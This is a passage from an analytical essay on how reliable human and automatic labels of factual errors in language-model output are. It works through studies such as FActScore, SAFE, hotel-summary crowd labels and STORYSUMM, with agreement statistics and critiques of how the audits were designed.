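Deleted nonsense also adds to the count, although it doesn't represent additional factual errors. An answer about the director Andrei Konchalovsky ends with fragments such as "18% White" after a film title. All four rewriters removed this text, while the people marking spans disagreed about individual symbols in it, including percent signs and brackets. Rewriting gave more consistent labels here because anyone who wants a readable answer would delete all of the nonsense. But the rewriters still disagreed about other parts of the answer. One kept a film that the others deleted, and some changed the spelling of the director's name because it differed from the spelling in the question.

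The agreement scores are harder to interpret than the counts. Liu and colleagues first give agreement on rewriting as 79.61%, but report 0.756 when they compare rewriting with marking, and they don't explain the difference. Their score for marking spans, 0.462, is surprisingly low, because two people who marked tokens at random, at the same rate, would agree on at least half of them. With six annotators, the lowest possible score for a token is 0.4, when they split three to three, so an average of 0.462 would mean that they were close to evenly split on most of the text.

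Annotators can agree less than half the time when they mark very different amounts of text, and some may have marked whole sentences while others marked single words. The low agreement could also come from an error in the calculation. Mu-SHROOM's soft labels can omit text that nobody marked, as they do for "Chance the Rapper" in the example above. If Liu and colleagues averaged only over the listed spans, they would have left out this text, on which all the annotators agreed. They don't say how they handled unmarked text, and this mistake would make rewriting look much better by comparison.

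Neither score is corrected for chance, although Liu and colleagues describe their measure as a binary version of Fleiss' kappa. Their other figures allow a rough correction of the rewriting score. Each participant deleted about 237 tokens per answer. If agreement doesn't depend on an answer's length, the reported scores and counts imply that answers averaged about 315 to 380 tokens, so participants deleted well over half the text. If they had deleted tokens at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 53% to 63% of them, so kappa is roughly 0.35 to 0.56. This is clearly better than chance, but much less impressive than the reported 79.61%.

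Rewriting still looks worth trying, mainly because annotators have to work out the correct answer. An auditor can also check their corrections. Liu and colleagues didn't check a sample of the corrections against evidence, so we can't tell from the experiment how many deletions removed real errors or how many errors all four participants missed.

### Overlapping spans in hotel summaries

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reviewed some of the spans its crowd workers had marked as errors and found that many contained no error. The workers checked whether short highlights written by a language model were faithful to the hotel descriptions they were based on. Subjective praise such as "a local gem" did not count as an error. Two of the 124 workers checked each of the 496 highlights, marking spans and classifying each error as incorrect, misleading or impossible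 to check.

The two sets of labels, each combining the work of many people, overlapped very little. The table gives their F1 scores under two matching rules, where a score of 1 would mean that every span matched. The looser rule requires only that spans overlap, while the stricter rule also requires them to have the same error type. If one worker marked "2011" as incorrect and another marked "debuted in 2011" as misleading, the spans would match only under the looser rule.

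| | Spans overlap | Spans overlap and error type matches |
|---|---|---|
| Longer descriptions | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Shorter descriptions | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Different boundaries and categories probably explain some of this disagreement, but many of the marks were wrong. Experts on hotel content reviewed 60 marked spans and found no error in 32. Workers tended to mark information as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to search the text. This happened more with longer descriptions, yet the two sets of labels also overlapped more on those, possibly because both workers gave up on the same hard-to-find facts.

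Schmidtová and colleagues ran three pilot studies, recruited native English speakers with good approval rates, and paid a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks. One check was a highlight promising views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Despite these precautions, only 24% of the workers passed. The researchers conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine longer source texts with potentially subjective judgements.

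The researchers still used the crowd labels to test language models because they couldn't annotate enough highlights themselves. GPT-4o marked about twice as many errors as the crowd workers and often gave nonsensical reasons. Yet on the shorter descriptions, its spans matched one set of crowd labels slightly better than the other set did, with F1 scores of 0.289 versus 0.284 under the looser rule. A detector can evidently match human performance on this test while marking many errors that aren't there.

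## Biographies: checking one fact at a time against Wikipedia

The hotel workers had to decide both which words to mark and whether they were wrong. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave these jobs to different people. One group finalized the list of atomic facts in a biography, and another labelled each fact using Wikipedia. Their score, FActScore, is the percentage of facts in a model's biographies that Wikipedia supports. Researchers have since used the human labels to test automatic checkers, including SAFE, which the next section covers.

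### From a name to a set of labels

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across regions of the world and levels of fame. They requested a biography of each person from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. They removed refusals and kept everything else as written.

InstructGPT then split each sentence into atomic facts, and people corrected the result. They split its facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so InstructGPT probably tended to split too finely. Its prompt includes an example sentence stating that in 1963 Michael Collins joined the third group of astronauts selected by NASA. The sample answer splits this into five facts, each repeating the last and adding a detail: he became an astronaut, he was in the third group, and so on up to the year. A wrong year would make only one of the five facts false,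 but all five would be false if Collins had never been an astronaut.

FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so how a sentence is split affects the score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared splitting methods on the same biographies and found that they produced different numbers of facts and different FActScores. Some methods also produced facts that the original sentence didn't contain. Wikipedia often didn't support these, so splitting errors lowered the biography's score.

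The annotators were Upwork freelancers who listed fact-checking as a skill and had passed a two-hour qualification test. They earned $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost $4 to annotate. At those rates, an annotator had at most 16 minutes, or under half a minute per fact, to label about 34 facts, choose a supporting Wikipedia sentence for each one that passed, and correct the text. Annotators worked on all three biographies of a person together, which saved time but meant that one overlooked page could affect the labels for all three systems.

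Annotators labeled each fact Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. Most of the Irrelevant facts from ChatGPT and InstructGPT elaborated on a claim already labeled Not-supported. For example, if the annotator couldn't confirm that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, the statement that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show became Irrelevant, even though it is true.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
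|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score without Irrelevant facts (estimate) | 49% | 65% | 85% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| Kappa (estimate) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The estimates in the table, which use the published share of each label, show that Irrelevant facts lower a system's score as much as unsupported ones do. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and leaving out its Irrelevant facts would raise its score by about 14 points.

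These scores are now out of date. On the same 183 names, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 94.5% for biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% for about 500 words. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, calculated those figures with an automatic checker that could also search the web, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

### What 88% agreement leaves open

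Two annotators labelled the biographies of 10% of the people, or about 18 of the 183. The other biographies had one annotator each. The kappas suggest good agreement overall if the biographies with two annotators resemble the rest. But for PerplexityAI, annotators disagreed on 12% of the facts, which is about the same as the share labelled Not-supported.

Two annotators who agree on 88% of the facts in a 50-fact biography disagree on six. Suppose they both accept 36 of the other 44 and reject eight. If one annotator accepts all six disputed facts and the other rejects them all, their scores are 84% and 72%, a gap of 12 points. If each accepts a different three of the six, both scores are 78%, though they still disagree on six facts. Disagreements over whether a fact is Not-supported or Irrelevant don't affect the score, because both labels count the same.

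As with the news summaries, averaging removes much of this noise if the disputes go either way at random. Two annotators' scores for such a biography would typically differ by about 5 points, but their averages over PerplexityAI's 166 or so biographies would differ by less than half a point. But averaging would not remove a consistent difference in strictness. If one annotator always rejected the doubtful facts and another always accepted them, their averages would still differ by 12 points.

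Strictness seems to explain some of the disputes. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of them to debatable facts. For instance, one biography called Chadwick Boseman a producer, but he had produced only one music video. Another 21% came from annotators' mistakes. An annotator could easily miss that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, because the information was in a table on the England team's page.

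An annotator was mistaken in 21% of disputes, which amounts to only 2.5% of PerplexityAI's facts. This figure excludes mistakes that both annotators made, because those cause no dispute. An auditor could use the saved sentences to look for wrongly accepted facts, but Min and colleagues don't report auditing a random sample of Supported labels, so we don't know the annotators' recall.

### Absent from Wikipedia or false

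The instructions required annotators to search all of English Wikipedia and ignore other sources and their own knowledge. They had to label a fact Not-supported if Wikipedia contradicted it or they couldn't find it there. The label is therefore closer to a judgement of faithfulness to Wikipedia than to a finding of factual error.

Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that had been labeled Not-supported. In 13, Wikipedia directly contradicted the biography. For example, one biography called the baseball player Eric Hacker pitcher of the year, but Wikipedia listed him as pitcher of the week. In seven, the reviewers inferred an error mainly because Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have if it were true, such as the charitable donations in the generated biography of the actor Kang Ji-hwan. Five facts were subjective, and in three the annotators had made a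 mistake, typically by missing support on another page. Of the remaining two, one was irrelevant and the other involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

To check how often Not-supported facts were actually true, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of them from ChatGPT's biographies of lesser-known people. They confirmed three (10%), including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention. If 10% of all ChatGPT's Not-supported facts were true, its score would rise by about 3 points. But with only 30 facts, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, and a failed search doesn't prove that the other 27 facts were false.

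### New labels from the open web

Zhao and colleagues had people label biographies without the Wikipedia rule. They used 18 new biographies from Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o rather than the 2023 ones. After 40 minutes of training and a practice round of 50 items, three university students each labelled all 786 atomic facts in the new biographies. The majority label for each fact became the reference label.

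All three students agreed on 685 facts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. The average pair agreed on 91% of facts, about the same as in the 2023 study, so open web access didn't obviously make agreement worse. The comparison is rough, though, because the students had only two labels to choose from and the biographies were different. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 disputes and attributed 24% to mistakes. Some students missed an award won by the actor Antonio Gasalla because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it.

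The automatic version of FActScore matched these reference labels on only 69.97% of the facts. Accepting every fact would probably have matched more of them. The kappa and the number of unanimous labels imply that the majority of annotators accepted between 72% and 80% of the facts, assuming they accepted more than they rejected.

It would be wrong to read the 70% as the accuracy of the 2023 human labels. The people and the automatic checker worked with different evidence:

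| | Who judged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, human labels | Freelance fact-checkers | All of English Wikipedia |
| FActScore, automatic | A language model | Passages from one Wikipedia page |
| Zhao and colleagues' labels | Three students | The open web |

Zhao and colleagues write that the 2023 annotators could use only preset pages, but this conflicts with the annotators' instructions. They attribute the low agreement mainly to limited coverage, citing a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The checker rejected this fact because Flaherty's Wikipedia page didn't mention the director, though the film's page did. A human annotator following the 2023 instructions could have opened the film's page and accepted the fact, so the error came from the checker's search, not from a gap in Wikipedia. The checker also judged each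 fact without its surrounding text, so it can't verify who directed "the film" if the fact doesn't name it.

To separate the two causes, someone would have to label the same 786 facts using only Wikipedia. Those labels would differ from the students' mostly because of the evidence, and from the automatic ones because of the checker. Without them, the best clue is the earlier web search, which suggested that about 3% of ChatGPT's facts were true but missing from Wikipedia. That is much less than the 30% mismatch, so the checker probably caused most of the mismatch. The choice of evidence could matter more for newer models if their biographies include more obscure but true details.

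Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, begins with the same kind of Wikipedia check. It then rewrites each rejected fact to make sense on its own and searches for it on Google. Agreement with the students rose to 89.31%, but BAFE changed the evidence, the wording and the model that judged the rejected facts, so the gain can't be attributed to the web search alone.

### How much the checker adds

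*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the automatic checker. Annotators judged 300 claims, 200 of them from biographies, against Wikipedia and web evidence separately. When they used Wikipedia, as the checker does, and both gave the same label, they confirmed 76% of its "supported" verdicts and 78% of its "unsupported" ones. For VeriScore, which relies on web search, they confirmed 97% of "supported" verdicts but only 65% of "unsupported" ones. These figures are not overall error rates, because the researchers balanced the sample across different kinds of claim and the comparisons exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

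Checkers can also give the same biographies very different scores. In Lage and Ostermann's *OpenFActScore* (2025), two versions of the original checker, both using Wikipedia and the same splitting method, scored GPT-4's biographies at 73.1% and 59.9%. The paper's own version, which uses openly available models for both splitting and checking, gave 50.1%. But across ten models, its scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with those from each of the original versions.

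Min and colleagues reported an error rate below 2% for a checker that made many mistakes, partly because they measured error as the difference between the automatic score and the human one. Wrongly accepted facts can therefore cancel out wrongly rejected ones. One version of the checker gave ChatGPT a score of 58.7%, close to the human score of 58.3%, but its F1 score for identifying individual unsupported facts was only 0.71.

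### True facts about different people

A biography can be false even when every atomic fact in it is correctly labeled as supported. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an example in which a Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has a swimmer of that name who was born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The biography gets a FActScore of 100% because each date has support, even though it combines two men into one who never existed.

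Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. The annotator matches each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best and accepts only the facts which that page supports. If the swimmer's page is the best match for the Hanley biography, the annotator rejects the death date.

The test of the method used names shared by several people. Each model received Wikipedia passages that could come from more than one person's page. Three fact-checkers from Upwork labelled 100 paragraphs from each model, at $2 per paragraph.

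| | FActScore | D-FActScore | Agreement on D-FActScore labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 84.2% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name. The test was made deliberately hard by using such ambiguous names, so the score gaps don't show how often people get mixed up in ordinary biographies.

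Agreement was lowest for Llama, although only ten paragraphs per model had two annotators. This may be because one early choice can affect many labels. If one annotator matches a paragraph to the swimmer and another to the football figure, they will disagree about almost every date and achievement. Chiang and Lee report 90% to 100% agreement on how many people a paragraph seemed to describe, but they do not report agreement on which people those were.

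The gaps may also overstate what the 2023 annotators would have missed. For the FActScore column, Chiang and Lee asked people to ignore the context and accept a fact if any Wikipedia page supported it. The 2023 annotators had to consider the context. If a sentence said that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize while at the Sorbonne, they could accept "Marie Curie was at the Sorbonne" only if she was there when she won. They also started from a page about a particular person, so a careful annotator might well have rejected the other Hanley's death date.

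D-FActScore addresses only confusion between people or things with the same name. Chiang and Lee also give a hypothetical sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other, and splitting the sentence into atomic facts removes that false causal claim.

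## Open-domain answers: when annotators and an automatic checker disagree

The automatic version of FActScore looks each fact up on one Wikipedia page, so it suits questions about a person but not most of what people ask a chatbot. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a checker that searches Google instead. Its verdicts often differed from the human labels from the biographies, and an audit of the disagreements found that SAFE was right in most of them.

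### How SAFE checks an answer

SAFE prompts a language model at every step. The model first splits a sentence into atomic facts. The earlier false sentence about Marie Curie, "In 1911 she won a second Nobel Prize, again in Physics", yields facts such as "She won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911". The model then rewrites each fact to stand alone, here by replacing "She" with "Marie Curie", so that a search engine can find results about the right person. *VERISCORE* (2024) explains that this step matters more for SAFE than for FActScore, whose checker already has the right person's page.

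Next, the model drops any fact it judges irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it sends queries to Google and judges whether the results support the fact. Results about the 1911 prize should mention Chemistry, so SAFE should reject this fact.

The search step is weak because SAFE reads only the snippets on the results page, not the pages themselves. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, SAFE rejected the statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays throughout his career because no snippet said so explicitly, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. In another, it concluded that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. SAFE sends five queries per fact, but here they returned much the same misleading text.

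SAFE's relevance check can also wrongly exclude claims. *VERISCORE* examined the facts that SAFE dropped from five texts and found that 42% were tautologies or not claims at all, but SAFE also dropped relevant claims that it should have checked. The VeriScore checker has no relevance filter, so irrelevant claims can raise a model's score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that removing these claims lowered the scores of models that give long answers by 4 to 15 percentage points.

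### The audit of 100 disagreements

SAFE and the human annotators gave the same label to 72% of roughly 16,000 facts, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was judged right in 76.

If the sample is representative, SAFE was right and the annotators were wrong on about 21% of all the facts (0.28 × 0.76), or some 3,400. With only 100 disagreements in the sample, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 23%. In the other 24 cases, both labels could be wrong, because a fact can be supported, unsupported or irrelevant. So the annotators were right and SAFE was wrong on at most 7% of the facts.

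The audit did not cover the facts on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, which make up nearly three quarters of the total. Some of the labels they agreed on must be wrong. For example, Wikipedia pages often rank high in Google's results, so a mistake on Wikipedia could mislead both SAFE and the annotators. The table shows how the accuracy of each depends on the number of mistakes they share.

| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | SAFE's accuracy (at least) | Annotators' accuracy (at most) |
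|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 79% |
| 10% | 86% | 72% |
| 20% | 79% | 64% |

The lower limits for SAFE apply if it was wrong in all 24 of the other cases, and the upper limits for the annotators apply if they were right in all of them. SAFE leads by at least 14 points in every row, since a shared mistake counts equally against both. The audit is therefore decent evidence that SAFE was more accurate than the annotators, at least by the judges' standard, but poor evidence of how accurate either was.

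It also changes the meaning of the 72%. If the human labels are at most 79% accurate, a perfect checker would match them on at most 79% of the facts. A researcher who treated those labels as correct would conclude that the checker was wrong on at least 21% of them.

### Why the labels differed

If the audit's 21% error rate is right, the annotators mostly made the same mistakes. Two people who each mislabelled 21% of the facts independently would agree on at most about 67% of them. But when Min and colleagues had two people label the same biographies, the pairs agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on the model. This suggests that something about the task led annotators to the same wrong labels, since careless mistakes would have fallen on different facts more often.

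One possible explanation is that the annotators could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a true fact was missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions would reject it, and any judge with access to the web would agree with SAFE.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. A small web search by Min and colleagues suggested that only about 3% of ChatGPT's facts were of this kind. Even the top of the plausible range, 8% or 9%, is well below 21%.

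Relevance may account for some of the rest. Annotators labelled roughly 10% to 16% of each model's facts Irrelevant, often because the fact elaborated on a claim they had already rejected. SAFE checks whether a fact is relevant to the prompt, so it could keep one of these and find support for it. If the comparison counted such cases as disagreements, they could make up a good part of the 28% even if neither the annotators nor SAFE misjudged a fact.

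To find out, someone could relabel the disputed facts using only Wikipedia and count the disputes over relevance separately. Without that, I read the 21% as the share of labels that a judge with different evidence, and perhaps different rules, would change.

The choice of evidence can make a checker look more accurate in other comparisons too. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), two people with at least a bachelor's degree in the field judged scientific claims, relying mainly on web snippets that VeriScore had retrieved. VeriScore matched their labels better than a rival checker did, but the paper warns that this may only be because VeriScore and the annotators used the same snippets. The annotators agreed with each other on 72% of claims (kappa 0.30), and VeriScore agreed with the human labels on 69% (kappa 0.27). VeriScore therefore did almost as well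 as a second annotator, though agreement was fairly low in both cases.

### Whether SAFE was "superhuman"

Wei and colleagues wrote that language-model agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that the claim would need a comparison with expert fact-checkers, and asked for details of the annotators' qualifications, pay and working methods.

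Min and colleagues had already published many of those details, which only partly fit Marcus's description. The annotators were freelance fact-checkers who had passed a test, but they had to work quickly and use only Wikipedia. A professional fact-checker might not have done much better under those conditions. The comparison therefore doesn't support a claim about people in general. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) say only that the method sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

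Marcus's objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't make the labels any more reliable. Researchers were judging automatic checkers against the work of these annotators, not that of ideal fact-checkers.

Cost is the usual reason for not hiring experts. VentureBeat reports that SAFE was about 20 times cheaper than the human annotators, who cost $4 per biography, or about 12 cents per fact. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports paying about $7.50 per claim for more careful work. Three professional annotators checked each of 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. For each claim, they used up to ten web pages from preselected sources, judged whether the claim was true on a stated date, and saved the passage they relied on.

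At that price, relabelling all 16,000 biography facts would cost about $120,000. An expert audit of 100 disagreements and 100 agreements would cost $1,500 and address both Marcus's objection and the problem of shared mistakes.

Professional annotators don't remove all the uncertainty. In the Japanese study, 29% of claims ended up with the label "not enough information", although nearly every claim had candidate pages to read. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and another found nothing, the label followed the evidence. This rule makes sense for open-domain answers, where a failed search proves little. Two more annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators were given the passage behind the original judgement, so the check tested how people read the evidence, not whether they would have found it.

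### Planted errors in pairs of answers

Findeis and colleagues planted the errors themselves to avoid the question of who should judge. They took 100 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions released with SAFE, and had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each. They asked for five sentences for 80 of the prompts and eight for the other 20. They then changed one to three details in one answer, such as names, numbers or dates, and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. The reference label was that the corrected answer was better.

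In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight.

Three non-expert annotators and several automatic judges then chose between the answers. Some of the judges could use a fact-checking tool, adapted from SAFE, that splits both answers into facts and searches the web for each one.

| | Matched the reference label |
|---|---|
| Human annotators, ties excluded | 77% |
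| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt and fact-checking tool | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt and fact-checking tool | 80% |

The lead over the human annotators is small. With 100 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and changing the prompt alone moved GPT-4o's score by 15 points. The human figure also leaves out the 18% of judgements in which the annotator called a tie. Counting each tie as half right lowers it to about 72%, and the annotators picked the better answer in only 63% of all judgements.

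The gain seems to have come from making GPT-4o check the answers fact by fact, since giving it a search tool alone did not notably improve its results. A hurried person choosing between two fluent answers may not check each fact.

The reference labels are better grounded than SAFE's audit, because Findeis and colleagues knew where they had put the errors. The labels are still imperfect, because GPT-4o-mini probably made other mistakes and the researchers corrected only the obvious ones. An annotator who spotted two of the remaining mistakes in the supposedly better answer could have had good reason to reject it. Annotators were also giving preferences, so some may have chosen the answer that read better.

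The two-answer format may also have made the errors easier to find. A reader who sees "nine storeys" in one answer and "eight" in the other knows what to look up. In ordinary factuality work, annotators check a single answer without such hints, so they might well miss more errors.

### How developers check their graders

AI developers now use similar graders to measure their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report published with the model, describes a grader with web access that looks for major and minor errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. To validate it, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted, and their assessments agreed with the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly find more errors than the people did.

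This is much the same design as the SAFE audit, and it also misses mistakes that the annotators and the grader share. The annotators saw only claims that the grader had extracted, so they couldn't catch an error in a sentence it had skipped. The card's account of the check doesn't give the number of claims, the annotators' backgrounds or the share of disagreements in which the grader was judged correct.

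The 75% is also puzzling beside the error rates that the grader produced. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, gives these shares of incorrect claims:

| Model | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% |

If the claims in the human check resembled these, the grader would have flagged at most about 13% of them. Claims flagged only by the grader could then explain at most 13 points of the 25-point disagreement, so people must have flagged at least another 12% that the grader had accepted. The grader could still have found more real errors, but only if many of those human flags were false alarms. Alternatively, OpenAI may have picked a sample with an unusually high share of flagged claims, or counted a dispute over major and minor errors as a disagreement. In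 either case, the 75% agreement rate wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic.

An imperfect grader can still rank models correctly, but its false alarms matter more as models improve. The chart implies that gpt-5-thinking makes 65% fewer incorrect claims than o3. If 2 percentage points of each model's rate were false alarms, the true rates would be 2.5% and 10.7%, a drop of 77%. If the grader instead missed half of each model's errors, both true rates would be twice the reported ones, and the drop would stay at 65%.

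OpenAI used a different grader for prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI doesn't mention a human check in its description of this grader, even though o3 graded its own answers as well as those of other models.

Sampling claims by verdict covers agreements as well as disagreements. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests the encyclopedic knowledge of language models, showed a human expert 30 claims checked against the web, ten for each of the automatic judge's three possible verdicts. The expert agreed least often with "refuted", typically because it was unclear whether the evidence contradicted the claim or just didn't mention it. This design can reveal claims that an annotator and the judge both wrongly accepted, which an audit of disagreements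 would miss. But the expert saw the judge's evidence and was asked whether its verdict was right, which makes it easy to go along with the judge. *LLMpedia* also argues that its overall rates are reliable because the disagreements largely cancel out, but as with FActScore's automatic checker, that doesn't make the individual verdicts reliable.

OpenAI's more recent evaluations use harder prompts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) measures errors on conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) adds a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts and again uses a grader with web access.

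Neither card's section on hallucinations reports a new human check. OpenAI may have run one without publishing it, or may be relying on the 2025 result. But agreement on everyday ChatGPT conversations is weak evidence that a grader can judge a difficult medical or legal answer. Testing whether it can would require annotators who know the field.

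## Story summaries: errors that agreeing annotators missed

Annotators miss errors even in summaries of short stories, which take no specialist knowledge or web search to check because all the evidence is in a page or two of text. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had several groups label the same summaries using different methods. Each group found errors that the others missed, and the group whose members agreed most with each other missed the most errors.

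The 32 stories, which average 767 words, came from amateur writers on Reddit. They were obscure enough that the models' training data probably contained no summaries of them. Three models summarised each story, giving 96 summaries of about 139 words. Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2 summarised 11 of the stories, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 summarised the other 21.

The labels measure faithfulness. A summary failed if it misrepresented a detail of the story or added one that the story didn't support. Annotators ignored commentary, such as a closing sentence about the value of friendship.

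### Choosing the annotators

In a recruitment test, four workers from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork judged each summary as a whole. Each group's verdict was "faithful" if at least three of its four workers accepted the summary. The Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of summaries faithful and the Upwork workers found 64%. The authors did the same task and found 45% faithful.

These percentages match the published results for the 33 summaries by the older models, so the groups apparently rejected one, 12 and 18 of them. The study's final labels mark 25 of the 33 as unfaithful. Those 25 include all 12 that the Upwork group rejected, although its votes didn't count towards the labels. Picking 12 summaries at random would have found about nine of the 25. The Mechanical Turk group found at most one.

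The voting rule makes the gap between the platforms look larger than it was for individual workers. A group rejected a summary only if at least two of its four members did. If workers decided independently and all summaries were equally hard, each Mechanical Turk worker rejected about 7% of summaries and each Upwork worker about 31%. That is a fourfold difference, compared with twelvefold for the groups.

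Subbiah and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk for this kind of work. Four people per platform is a small sample, but Upwork freelancers also did far better than Mechanical Turk workers in Krishna and colleagues' earlier test with planted errors.

The authors' 45% is not an independent standard for judging either group. They had designed the study, expected to find errors, and discussed each disagreement until they agreed, while the workers voted alone. The authors may have noticed more errors or just read more strictly. The final labels don't show which, because they count every summary the authors rejected as unfaithful.

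### Three ways to label the same summaries

For the main study, three Upwork workers who had passed a short test marked each sentence as faithful, unfaithful or commentary. They explained each unfaithful label, and each earned $100 for labeling all 96 summaries. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two workers marked the same sentence unfaithful. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, high enough that many researchers would have used the labels without further checks.

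Subbiah and colleagues suspected that the workers had still missed errors, so they tried two other methods. In one, three of the authors judged each summary as a whole before seeing anyone else's labels. At first, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, compared with about 26% expected by chance. They discussed the rest until they agreed, and the whole process took about ten hours.

In the other method, GPT-4 suggested possible errors in each summary. Three new Upwork workers wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion, then judged the summary.

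In the study's final, merged labels, a summary is unfaithful if the sentence workers or the authors rejected it, or if the third group rejected it and the authors confirmed the rejection on review. Under these labels, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful, up from 35 with the sentence labels alone.

| | Sentence by sentence | Authors | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.85 | 0.27 (before discussion) | 0.23 |
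| Summaries rejected | 35 | 43 | 65 |
| Easy cases found | 14 of 14 (by definition) | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Hard cases found | 21 of 21 (by definition) | 11 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Share of the 60 in the merged labels | 58% | 72% | 83% |
| Found by this method alone | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A summary is an easy case if all three sentence workers rejected the same sentence in it, and a hard case if only two did. Both of the other methods found nearly all the easy cases, but the authors found only about half of the hard ones.

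The kappas aren't directly comparable, because the first is for sentences and the other two are for whole summaries. The first may be high partly because workers could easily agree on which sentences were commentary.

If the sentence workers had worked independently and all errors had been equally visible, 14 easy (unanimous) cases and 21 hard (two-to-one) cases would mean that each worker caught about two thirds of the unfaithful summaries. A majority vote would then miss about 12. According to the merged labels, it missed 25, which suggests that the workers tended to miss the same errors.

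### "Her heart was mine"

One of the stories shows how that can happen. A man asks a woman to be his valentine, and when she says yes he tells the reader, "Her heart was mine," which he means literally. He spends the next day dreaming of her and makes pasta. When she arrives, she is puzzled to see only one plate. He stabs her, cuts out her heart and eats it, as he has done with a different woman every year.

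Claude 2's summary opens by saying that the protagonist dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. This error is missing from the sentence workers' labels. A reader checking the sentence will probably look at the start of the story, where the man prays for a yes and daydreams about the woman. Only the ending reveals that he wanted something other than love from her. Because the summary describes the murder correctly, readers have little reason to question its first sentence. A second or third reader is likely to check it the same way and also accept it.

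Not everyone would call this an error. The man refers to his next victim as a new love, and the summary later explains that he sees the killing as an expression of love. ChatGPT's summary of the same story contains a clearer error, which only the authors noticed. It says that he prepares a meal for the woman, but in the story he sets one plate, for himself.

### Suggestions from a model

The workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found the most errors, but 15 of their 65 rejections were false alarms. In one story, a character lives under a curse aimed at her father, and the summary called her a victim of it. GPT-4 suggested this was wrong because the father was the target, and the workers agreed, although the character says the curse condemned her to this life.

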